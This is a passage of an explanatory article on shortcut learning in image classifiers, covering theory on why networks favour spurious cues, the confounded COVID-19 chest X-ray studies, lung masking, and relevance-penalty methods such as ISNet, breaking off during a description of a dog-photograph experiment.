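# Shortcut learning in small labelled datasets, and the effect of restricting a model's inputs to chosen regions

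## What a shortcut is, and why few labels make it more likely

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gives correct answers on its training data, and on test data of the same kind, by relying on a cue that has little to do with the task. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-documented case in an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. The classifier's accuracy on the collection's test images was excellent, but it had come to depend on a source tag, a small piece of text near the edge of about a fifth of the horse photographs. It no longer recognised the horse when the researchers cut the tag out of such a photograph, and it changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a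 Ferrari.

One remedy is to decide in advance which part of an input the model may use (the animal, the lungs, the speech) and to remove or discount the rest. This is most appealing when labelled examples are scarce, because a small dataset has few examples that contradict a misleading cue. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that highlighting a few relevant input features improved both accuracy and robustness when the training data alone were insufficient. How much this restriction can help depends on where the misleading cues come from.

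### Core features, spurious features and confounders

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed. It had learned to classify by position, which gave the right answer for every training picture.

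Shape is the core feature in this problem because it predicts the label for the intended reason. Position is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Core and spurious features often occur together because of a confounder, a circumstance that affects both the input and the label. If one hospital treats sicker patients and stamps its scans with its own marker, the marker predicts illness although it has nothing to do with disease.

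The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) found that researchers use all of these terms, along with "Clever Hans behaviour", for the same basic problem. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

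Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal definition. Split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and write $y$ for the label. Then

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

The sign $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In training, someone who knows the core feature can guess the label better by also knowing the spurious feature. In deployment, the spurious feature no longer improves that guess.

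This formula is stricter than ordinary usage. A bird's species can be identified from its anatomy alone, so the background adds nothing for a perfect observer of the anatomy. The background would therefore not count as spurious under the formula, even if a network relied on it entirely. Real networks extract the anatomy imperfectly, especially from few examples, so the background gives them a good deal of extra information. The looser definition, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use, covers both situations and fits most of the experimental work better.

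### Why training favours easy cues

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the labelled examples. Each example pairs an image with a label but, as Steinmann and colleagues point out, does not state what defines the class. The network can therefore learn any rule that lowers the loss. Which rule it learns depends partly on how quickly it can learn each one, and several theoretical results from 2026 address this effect.

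The most detailed analysis is in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026). The inputs are strings of values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values agree or differ (the logical operation XOR), so neither value predicts the label alone. A third value equals the label in all but a small fraction of examples, and the remaining values are noise. A two-layer network, trained by the standard method of repeated small corrections, learns to use the third value first, and its weight on that value grows exponentially. The network soon classifies most examples correctly and with high confidence. These examples then produce hardly any further correction, so the XOR feature stops developing. In the limit of long inputs, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third value matches the label and to zero on the exceptions.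 This happens even when there is enough data for the network to have learned XOR if the third value had been absent.

The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, some units of the network learned XOR later in training, while others kept the cue. So a network can still learn the core feature if enough examples contradict the shortcut.

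Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a compatible result for linear networks. When most training examples cluster by a shared cue, training fits the direction of that cue fastest. Because examples within each cluster vary, the cue also keeps a larger share of the output after training has converged. Their experiments on ResNet-18, a common image network, were consistent with this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar early lead for the shortcut in another simplified setting. None of these proofs covers a large modern network on real images, but they agree that the shortcut is learned first.

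Those results are about speed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring in the number of examples directly. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length for a candidate model $p$ is, up to a constant,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per example lost to its imperfect predictions, and $N$ is the number of examples. A shortcut is cheap to describe but loses more per example. Setting the totals for the two rules equal gives the dataset size at which the core rule becomes the cheaper one:

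$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

Suppose the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves half a bit per example. The two break even at 2,000 examples, and with fewer examples the shortcut gives the shorter total description.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether a digit was below or above five and the digit's colour offered an easier but unreliable clue. Across their experiments, the dataset sizes at which trained networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. They also built the reverse case, in which a strip of pixels identified the source of each image. Using the strip meant memorising many separate patterns, which was worthwhile only with a lot of data, and more examples shifted the network away from the digit's shape.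 Small datasets therefore encourage networks to use simple spurious cues but protect against complicated ones. The theory assumes that candidate rules use entirely separate features, which is seldom true in real tasks. It also suggests why pretraining may help: a network that has already learned useful structure from other data needs fewer new bits to express the core rule.

### Cues that fade with more data, and cues that do not

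Some false cues are coincidences. Suppose a yes-or-no property is unrelated to the label and present in any image with probability one half. Among $n$ examples, it matches every label with probability $2^{-n}$ and is the opposite of every label with the same probability. It separates the classes perfectly in both cases, so the chance of a perfect separation is $2^{1-n}$. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, derive the same expression for a cue that takes one value on all $n$ examples of the rarer class.

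This number is tiny for a single cue, but an image offers many candidates. Among a million independent cues, about two would separate 20 examples perfectly. With 40 examples, the expected number falls to about 0.000002. Imperfect cues disappear a little more slowly as examples are added. About 400 of the million would get at least 18 of 20 examples right, in one direction or the other, while the expected number that get at least 36 of 40 right is 0.2. Properties of real images are not independent coin tosses, so these figures illustrate how quickly coincidences become rare, but are not estimates for any real dataset. A rule built on coincidence also fails on fresh examples from the same source, so an ordinary test of reasonable size will expose it.

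Confounders are harder to remove, because they come from how the data were produced, and collecting more data in the same way reproduces them. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those that selection introduces (only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature). More data of the same kind removes neither, and Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about datasets larger by orders of magnitude.

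In an extreme example of shortcut learning, Peter Schilling, Brandon Hill and Frances Koback trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Their study was published in *Scientific Reports* and is described in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The dataset was large, with over 25,000 images according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knee X-rays do not show what a patient eats or drinks, and the researchers did not attribute the results to chance.

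The X-rays do contain a good deal of information about the patient and the clinic. ZME Science reports that networks identified the clinical site with 98.2% accuracy and the patient's sex with 98.7%. If men and women in the collection differed in their drinking, or if the clinics served populations that did, a network could use that difference to predict beer drinking better than chance. When the researchers removed differences between sites or between makers of X-ray machines, the networks picked up other patterns. They could also learn the year the X-ray was taken. The researchers caution that a network's ability to learn such a variable does not prove that the diet model used it.

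More data would not have fixed the knee models, but scarcity still makes confounding worse because fewer examples contradict the cue. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, according to Lim and colleagues. At that rate, a set of 20,000 examples would contain about 1,000 that contradict the background cue. A set of 200 would contain only about 10, and a random draw could easily contain as few as 4.

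A network can memorise ten exceptions. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the cue fits the majority, the loss on those examples flattens, and the model then overfits the few that remain. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), uncorrected models often scored perfectly on the exceptions in their training data, but in several cases their accuracy on the worst subgroup was below 10% on unseen data.

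Adding examples of only one class helps up to a point. Hackstein and Bender used tissue images in which a hospital's characteristic look appeared in 90% of 100 positive examples and 10% of the negatives. Adding negatives at first improved average accuracy across the subgroups, but accuracy dropped again at 30 negatives per positive because the class imbalance disturbed training.

### How tests reveal a shortcut or hide it

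An in-distribution test uses held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples collected or constructed differently, so cues that worked in training may no longer work. Pfungst ran an out-of-distribution test when he stopped Hans from seeing the questioner. Researchers can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule only by running an out-of-distribution test or by scoring the exceptions separately.

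For example, suppose a classifier uses only a cue that agrees with the label in 95% of cases, and the two classes are equal in size. On test data from the same distribution as the training data, its accuracy is 95%, and its AUC and macro F1 are both 0.95. F1 combines precision (how many of the cases assigned to a class belong there) with recall (how many of the class's cases the model finds), and macro F1 averages the result over the classes. Macro F1 is useful when one class is rare. If 10 of 100 patients are ill and a model calls them all healthy, its accuracy is 90% but its macro F1 is only about 0.47. However, macro F1 doesn't reveal a shortcut unless the test data change. On a test set where the cue agrees with the label half the time, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 50% and its AUC to 0.5.

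Worst-group accuracy shows the problem more directly. It is the accuracy in the subgroup of test cases where the model does worst, with subgroups usually defined by label and cue together (waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, and so on). For the cue-only classifier it is zero, even on in-distribution test data. Computing it requires someone to have identified and labelled the cue.

It also requires enough test cases, and small projects rarely have them. A test set of 50 drawn at the 95% rate contains two or three exceptions, too few to estimate anything. Even plain accuracy is unreliable at that size. For a true accuracy of 80% on 50 cases, the 95% margin is

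$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points either way. A restriction that really cost five points could easily look harmless, or even beneficial.

Larger samples narrow the margin slowly. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) estimates that a typical study needs about 1,000 cases to narrow the interval to a full width of five points for balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), and more for AUC. Cross-validation, which rotates the same examples between training and testing, does not solve this. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found errors of about ±10% at 100 samples in brain imaging, and showed that the usual error estimate, based on the spread between rotations, is much too small. A wide margin and an undetected shortcut are separate problems. A very large in-distribution test would measure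 the cue-only classifier's 95% very precisely without revealing that the classifier relies on the cue.

### What restricting the input can and cannot remove

Restriction works on the supply of cues. People first choose a region of interest, the part of the input that the model should use, and usually record it as a mask, a map of what to keep and what to remove. The main forms are:

- early masking, which deletes everything outside the region before the network receives the input;
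- background replacement, which puts neutral or unrelated content where the original surroundings were;
- late masking, which lets the network process the whole input and then deletes the unwanted regions from its internal features;
- relevance penalties, which raise the training loss when a relevance map, an estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to the output, shows weight outside the region;
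- feature selection, which keeps only chosen measurements or internal features and drops the rest.

Restricting the inputs gives only modest protection against coincidences. If a mask removed nine-tenths of the million independent cues, the expected number that separate 20 examples perfectly would fall from about two to 0.2. Three or four more labelled examples would have the same effect. Restriction has an advantage over extra labels when the cue is a confounder. Deleting a hospital's marker from every scan removes that cue, however strongly it tracks the label, without anyone having to collect the missing counterexamples.

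Restricting the input to a region cannot remove a cue inside that region. Cropping an X-ray tightly around the knee would remove text at the border, but probably not the features of the bones that indicate the patient's sex, or the contrast characteristic of a particular machine. Such cues are also hard to find by masking, as *Mask of Truth* notes for anatomical confounders in the area of interest. Preparing the input can also introduce cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a second network, which had recognised horses properly, recognised aeroplanes partly by the uniform blue padding that preprocessing had added at the edges of the pictures.

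Restricting a model's inputs also lowers its legitimate predictive performance when it removes useful information along with the spurious cues. Tanaka and colleagues measured a similar loss in a setting without images. Their models used numerical summaries of a mathematical problem to predict which of two optimisation programs would do better on it. Both programs use only the order of the values they compare, so stretching the values while preserving their order leaves the right answer unchanged. A model with all the summaries scored an R² of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones (1 is perfect prediction, 0 no better than guessing the average). A model limited to summaries that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both. Recomputing all the summaries from ranks, which keep only the order of the values, gave 0.66 on both. Both restrictions removed the shortcut, but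 limiting the model to unaffected summaries discarded considerably more useful information than recomputing them all from ranks.

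## COVID-19 chest X-rays: small collections merged from different hospitals

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups used very small sets of chest X-rays to train neural networks to recognise the disease, and several reported accuracies above 90%. Most groups used a public repository that Joseph Cohen and colleagues had assembled from scientific publications and websites. It held only about 100 cases of COVID-19 with X-rays when the early models appeared, according to *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning* (Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues, 2020).

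### How source and diagnosis came to coincide

The repository contained few X-rays of people without COVID-19. According to a preprint by Tartaglione and colleagues, discarding positive images to balance the classes would have left almost no images. Researchers instead took negative images from older and much larger collections. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes several of these mergers. One group combined 50 images from Cohen's repository with 50 healthy ones from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and reported 98% accuracy. The Kaggle X-rays were of children, so the network may have been recognising age.

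When every positive X-ray comes from one source and every negative X-ray from another, anything that distinguishes the sources also distinguishes the diagnoses. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, describes this as worst-case confounding. Even a small sample of Waterbirds usually includes a few birds whose background doesn't match their type, but a fully confounded X-ray dataset has no such exceptions, however many images it contains. Methods that train a network to ignore the source fail here, because ignoring every difference between the sources would mean ignoring every difference between the diagnoses.

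Researchers had seen a milder version of this problem before the pandemic. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, published in 2018, used pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems. The training data came from two of them, with positive and negative cases from each, and the third was used as an outside test. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set from the first two systems.

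### What the networks had learned

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical model of the period using DenseNet-121, a common image network. They trained it separately on two datasets and tested each version on both. The first dataset, as was usual, combined COVID-19 images and negatives from different sources, with 408 positives from Cohen's repository and 112,120 negatives from a single American hospital. The second was meant to be cleaner, with 1,596 positives and 96,270 negatives, all from the Valencia region of Spain.

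The AUCs fell from 0.995 and 0.992 in distribution to 0.70 and 0.76 out of distribution, so the models lost about half to three-fifths of their advantage over guessing. The Spanish data did not solve the problem, perhaps because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups were collected at different times.

DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of this fall. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also did not close when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. That check mattered because images chosen for publication probably show the disease more clearly than images of patients with a positive laboratory test.

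They then used three methods to find the cues:

- Relevance maps measured how the output changed as each image was gradually blended in from a set of reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.
- A pair of generative networks learned to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and back again. They changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but also changed the side markers and the image borders. The classifiers usually accepted the altered images as members of the opposite class.
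- The researchers edited X-rays by hand. In one example, they gave a negative image the side marker from a positive one, and the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

The hand edits are the strongest evidence because they changed one thing at a time. They also show that the marker was not the only cue. When the positive image in the same swap received the negative image's marker, the model still gave it a probability of almost 99%. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the estimate considerably, matching a difference in patient positioning between the two collections.

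DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut can work on out-of-distribution test data. In both datasets, networks could identify the patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If such a property is correlated with COVID-19 in both, a model that relies on it will do well on the external test. The positioning cue worked in both of their datasets, so the external AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may overstate how much the models had learned about the disease.

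DeGrave told the Allen School in 2021 that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had deployed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Recognising the source with the lungs removed

A more direct test for a shortcut is to hide the lungs and see whether a network can still do the task. Maguolo and Nanni scaled each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a central square of up to 300 pixels, which hid most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, to identify which of four collections an image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections and 0.999 for some. Evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions barely lowered these figures.

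In a second experiment with the lungs hidden, they trained the network to separate Cohen's COVID-19 collection from two collections of negatives, then tested it with negatives from a third. The images no longer showed the disease, so a fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5. The results were 0.68, 0.62 and, with children's X-rays as the new negatives, 0.36 to 0.42. The children's images looked so unlike the other negatives that the network tended to classify them as COVID-19. Leaving a source out of training therefore removed much of the false success but introduced a different error.

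Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, applied the idea to diagnosis. They used COVIDx, a popular merged collection whose 13,958 training images included 517 of COVID-19. They trained a separate network on each version of the images to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, had an accuracy of 93.3% on whole images, 92.7% with the lungs removed and 91.7% with only the lungs. Removing the lungs leaves a lung-shaped hole, which might itself be informative, so they also covered the lungs with rectangles, and accuracy was still 89.7%.

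These results show that a network could score highly using only the area around the lungs. A network trained on whole images may still have used the lungs. A network trained without one cue may learn another, and the relevance maps did shift to areas such as the stomach and arms when the lungs were missing. *Mask of Truth* later applied the same kind of test to other chest X-rays and to eye photographs.

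### What a small collection could support

Tartaglione and colleagues tried both to remove the area around the lungs and to obtain better data. They collected a dataset called CORDA at a hospital in Turin, with 447 X-rays from 386 patients who came in with fever or respiratory symptoms during 15 days in March 2020. They labelled each image with the patient's swab test result, which gave 297 positive and 150 negative images.

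The researchers first spread each image's brightness values over a standard range (histogram equalisation) to reduce differences between machines. They then used a U-Net, a network that outlines objects, to find the lungs and delete everything else, and slightly blurred the edge of the mask. Finally, they rescaled the brightness values to lie between 0 and 1. This is early masking, because the classifier received only the prepared lungs.

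Masking did not make models trained on Cohen's repository accurate on CORDA, the Turin dataset. A ResNet-18 classified all 15 of the repository's test images correctly, but its balanced accuracy on CORDA was 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. It recognised 91% of the positives but only 20% of the negatives. COVID-Net instead recognised 98% of the negatives but only 12% of the positives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.55. The ResNet-18's perfect score on the repository is weak evidence because only five of the 15 test images were negative.

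Tartaglione and colleagues also tried adding COVID-negative X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou to CORDA. Balanced accuracy was 0.91 on a test set merged in the same way and 0.56 on CORDA alone. The size of this fall is doubtful because the published figures are inconsistent. They imply that the model misclassified about five of the merged set's 90 negatives but about 34 of CORDA's 45, although 45 of the merged set's negatives were supposed to come from CORDA. A plot of the network's internal features still supports the conclusion that it had learned to recognise Guangzhou X-rays. The Guangzhou images formed a cluster apart from the CORDA images, whatever the diagnosis, while negatives from an American collection did not.

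Pretraining introduced a further bias. With so few COVID-19 images, a natural step was to train the network first on a large set of other chest X-rays and then adjust it. When the researchers trained and tested on CORDA alone, balanced accuracy was 0.57 without pretraining, 0.56 after pretraining on the Guangzhou images and 0.67 after pretraining on the American ones. These differences are uncertain because CORDA's test set had only 45 negatives. On Cohen's repository, pretraining on the Guangzhou images worked better. Pretraining can make the intended rule easier to learn, as Marty and colleagues' theory suggests, but it also makes some features more available than others, and a few hundred new images may not be enough to correct a poor selection of features.

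### What happened when models saw only the lungs

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) made the fullest comparison of whole and masked X-rays in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. Their 2,678 images came from eight sources and covered COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. Of the 503 COVID-19 images, 418 came from Cohen's repository, while 1,000 of the 1,016 normal images came from a collection prepared by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They trained a U-Net to outline the lungs, corrected its poorer masks by hand, and cropped each image to its mask. Overlap with reference outlines was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

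Three common image networks were trained to predict the diagnosis, once from whole X-rays and again from the lungs alone. The networks were also trained separately to identify the source of each X-ray. In the table, the source score is the average F1 for the two main sources.

| Network | COVID-19 F1, whole image | COVID-19 F1, lungs only | Macro F1, whole image | Macro F1, lungs only | Source F1, whole image | Source F1, lungs only |
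|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Masking lowered the COVID-19 score by 3 to 13 points. Teixeira and colleagues still considered the masked models more trustworthy, because two kinds of relevance map highlighted mainly the lungs. They averaged the maps over the whole test set, which avoids showing only convincing examples. For the models trained on whole images, the maps often highlighted the upper corners, where X-rays carry printed text. One such label, "AP Portable", indicates a portable machine, which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand.

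That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because once the background is blank, a relevance map has little to highlight except the lungs, and it cannot show whether the model is using signs of disease or the look of a particular scanner. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, found the same pattern in a much larger collection, of over 79,500 X-rays. Of their three ways of preparing the images, isolating the lungs gave the lowest accuracy, 91.5%, but the explanations they judged clearest.

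The table does not show how much of the drop in performance was a loss of real diagnostic ability. Removing text and other shortcuts must have caused some of the drop, but removing useful anatomy may also have contributed, since the U-Net tended to leave out the area where the lung and heart overlap. Separating the two effects would require a test in which source and diagnosis were unrelated, which Teixeira and colleagues did not have.

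They came closest to testing on new sources by splitting the data in two, with COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository in one half and those from two other sources in the other. They then trained on each half and tested on the other. With lungs only, the best model had an average F1 of 0.74, and the AUC was 0.9. This is encouraging, but most of the negatives in both halves were RSNA images, so a model could still do well by recognising those images, which is the problem DeGrave and colleagues had warned about. The experiment also had no comparison with whole images, so it cannot show that masking improved performance on new sources.

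The source scores show that masking removed some of the confounding but left much of it. The networks still identified RSNA images with an F1 of about 0.9 from the lungs alone. The disease itself may explain part of this success, because a network that detects COVID-19 can use it to predict that the image came from Cohen's repository. ISNet, a later method tried on COVID-19 and tuberculosis X-rays, penalises use of the background during training instead of deleting the background, but like masking, it leaves the contents of the lungs unchanged.

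### How the source survives inside the lungs

Several steps in producing an X-ray file affect every pixel, including those in the lungs. The exposure and the detector influence the contrast between air, tissue and bone. The manufacturer's software then sharpens or smooths the image, and whoever exports it chooses which range of brightness to keep. Shrinking the image removes fine detail throughout. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports that many public COVID-19 images had been extracted from PDF files, reduced in resolution and processed by unknown methods. If the negative images came from hospital archives, a network could learn to label images as COVID-19 because they were slightly blurred.

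A lung mask cannot remove that blur. Histogram equalisation makes overall brightness more uniform, but it does not restore lost detail. Stronger corrections could damage the signs of COVID-19, because the disease also changes contrast and texture in an X-ray.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, devised a way to test for these cues. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves, changed the sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. The network could use only sharpness, since neither half showed disease. They trained a second detector on contrast in the same way, then applied both detectors to COVID-19 collections. If a detector can separate the positive from the negative X-rays, with an AUC well away from 0.5, the collection contains the shortcut that detector was trained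 to find.

On COVIDx, the sharpness detector had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three collections assembled by medical institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The detectors used whole X-rays, so they do not measure how much of each cue lies within the lungs, but sharpness and contrast are properties of the entire image. The detectors also cover only two of the possible cues.

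### The case for collecting better data

Instead of masking images, researchers can collect positive and negative cases in the same way. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating institution supply both. If each hospital contributes the same proportion of positives and processes all its images alike, knowing the hospital does not help to predict the diagnosis. This protects against cues that nobody has thought of and cues inside the lungs, without discarding any part of the image.

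Zhang and colleagues' results support this argument. They compared a model trained on COVIDx with one trained on about 25,000 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and the same months. The COVIDx model's AUC fell from 1.00 on its own test data to between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 on its own test data and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the outside collections. The two training collections differed in more than their confounding, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, the Henry Ford model was clearly the better one to use in a new hospital, despite its much lower score on its own test data.

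Collecting such data was difficult in early 2020 because it takes time. The Henry Ford collection covered eight months. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reported an early attempt from Lombardy. According to Maguolo and Nanni, it used 250 positive and 250 negative images for training and 110 for testing, and reached an AUC of 0.80. In Turin, about two-thirds of the X-rays collected at the peak of the outbreak were positive, so even a hospital that recorded both diagnoses had too few negatives. Tartaglione and colleagues added negatives from elsewhere to balance the classes, which again made an image's source a cue to its diagnosis.

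Collecting images from one hospital also leaves any confounding within that hospital in place. If doctors use portable machines for the sickest patients, the "AP Portable" label on the X-ray will predict severe disease there too. Masking can remove the label, but not the portable machine's effect on how the lungs look in the image.

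## Penalising use of the background during training

Lung masking changes a network's input during both training and use. A relevance penalty is a softer restriction that leaves the whole image intact and changes only the training loss. It needs the mask only during training, after which the model runs like an ordinary classifier.

How well the penalty works depends largely on the relevance map. The penalty acts on the map rather than directly on the network's use of the background, so a network can sometimes keep the penalty low while still using background cues.

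### The gradient as a relevance map

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. In essence, their loss is

$$L = L_C + \lambda \sum_i \left[(1 - M_i)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right]^2 ,$$

where $L_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $y$ is the network's output, and $M_i$ is 1 inside the region of interest and 0 outside it. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the gradient means that a background pixel counts equally whether it raises or lowers the output. If the penalty reaches zero, small changes to the background no longer affect the answer. That is a local guarantee, and removing a whole text marker is not a small change.

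Ross and colleagues reported that their models generalised much better when conditions differed between training and test, but their networks were small. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, applied the same penalty to networks of 19 and 121 layers and found it much less effective. Input gradients are noisy in networks that deep. The penalty also depends on the absolute size of the gradients outside the mask, so a network can reduce it by shrinking its gradients everywhere. Raising $\lambda$ lowered the penalty but often had little effect on the model's use of the shortcut. The model's scores with and without the cue became equal only when $\lambda$ was so large that its predictions were close to random.

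### Tracing relevance back through the layers

Bassi and colleagues replaced the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for explaining a network's output. LRP treats the score for one class as the total relevance to distribute. Each unit in the network sums contributions from the units below it, so LRP divides the unit's relevance among them in proportion to their contributions, working down layer by layer to the pixels.

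Let $a_j$ be the activity of unit $j$ in the lower layer and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the upper layer. The value of unit $k$ is $z_k = \sum_j w_{jk} a_j$, and the relevance that unit $j$ receives is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}\,a_j}{z_k + \operatorname{sign}(z_k)\,\varepsilon}\, R_k .$$

Suppose a unit has a value of 4 and a relevance of 4, and its inputs contributed 5 and −1. If we ignore the small constant $\varepsilon$, LRP passes back relevances of 5 and −1. Negative relevance marks evidence against the class.

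The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and it also accounts for most of the difference between an LRP map and a gradient. Bassi and colleagues prove that with $\varepsilon = 0$, in the common type of network whose units output zero when their total is negative, the LRP map equals the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. With $\varepsilon$ above zero, each active unit passes on only a fraction $z/(z+\varepsilon)$ of that signal, where $z$ is the unit's value. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, so a unit with a value of 1 passes on 99% and a unit with a value of 0.01 passes on half. Weakly active units count for less, which makes the map less noisy.

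### How ISNet uses the map

The resulting method is called ISNet, short for Implicit Segmentation Neural Network. For every training image, it computes the penalty as follows:

1. It makes an LRP map for every class, including the wrong ones. A marker can decide the answer by lowering the scores of the competing classes, and the map for the winning class would not show this.
2. It takes the absolute value of each map and divides it by the average relevance inside the mask. The penalty then measures the background relative to the foreground, so shrinking the whole map doesn't help.
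3. It discards the relevance inside the mask and averages the rest into a single number, $r$. An adjustable setting gives the strongest spots extra weight, so that a small marker cannot hide in a large, otherwise quiet background.
4. It adds a background penalty, which simplifies to $\ln(1+r)$ at the settings Bassi and colleagues used.
5. It adds a second penalty if the total relevance inside the mask leaves a range that is normal for an ordinary classifier.

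With $L_1$ for the background penalty and $L_2$ for the second penalty, the full loss is

$$L = (1-P)\,L_C + P\,(w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2),$$

where $P$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between classifying correctly and ignoring the background.

The last step guards against a failure that occurred when the researchers tried a simpler penalty, the ratio of background relevance to foreground relevance. The network produced a fine chessboard of strong positive and strong negative relevance across the region of interest. This pattern affected every class equally, so it did not help classification, but it made the total foreground relevance very large. The ratio was therefore small even though the network still used the background.

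### Planted shapes in 501 dog photographs

Bassi and colleagues measured reliance on the background directly by adding an artificial cue to the training photographs. They used 501 photographs of three dog breeds, with 240 for training, 60 for validation and 201 for testing. In training, every pug had a white triangle in the top left corner, every Tibetan mastiff a circle at the bottom left and every Pekingese a square at the bottom right. As in the fully confounded X-ray collections, no training photograph contradicted the cue.

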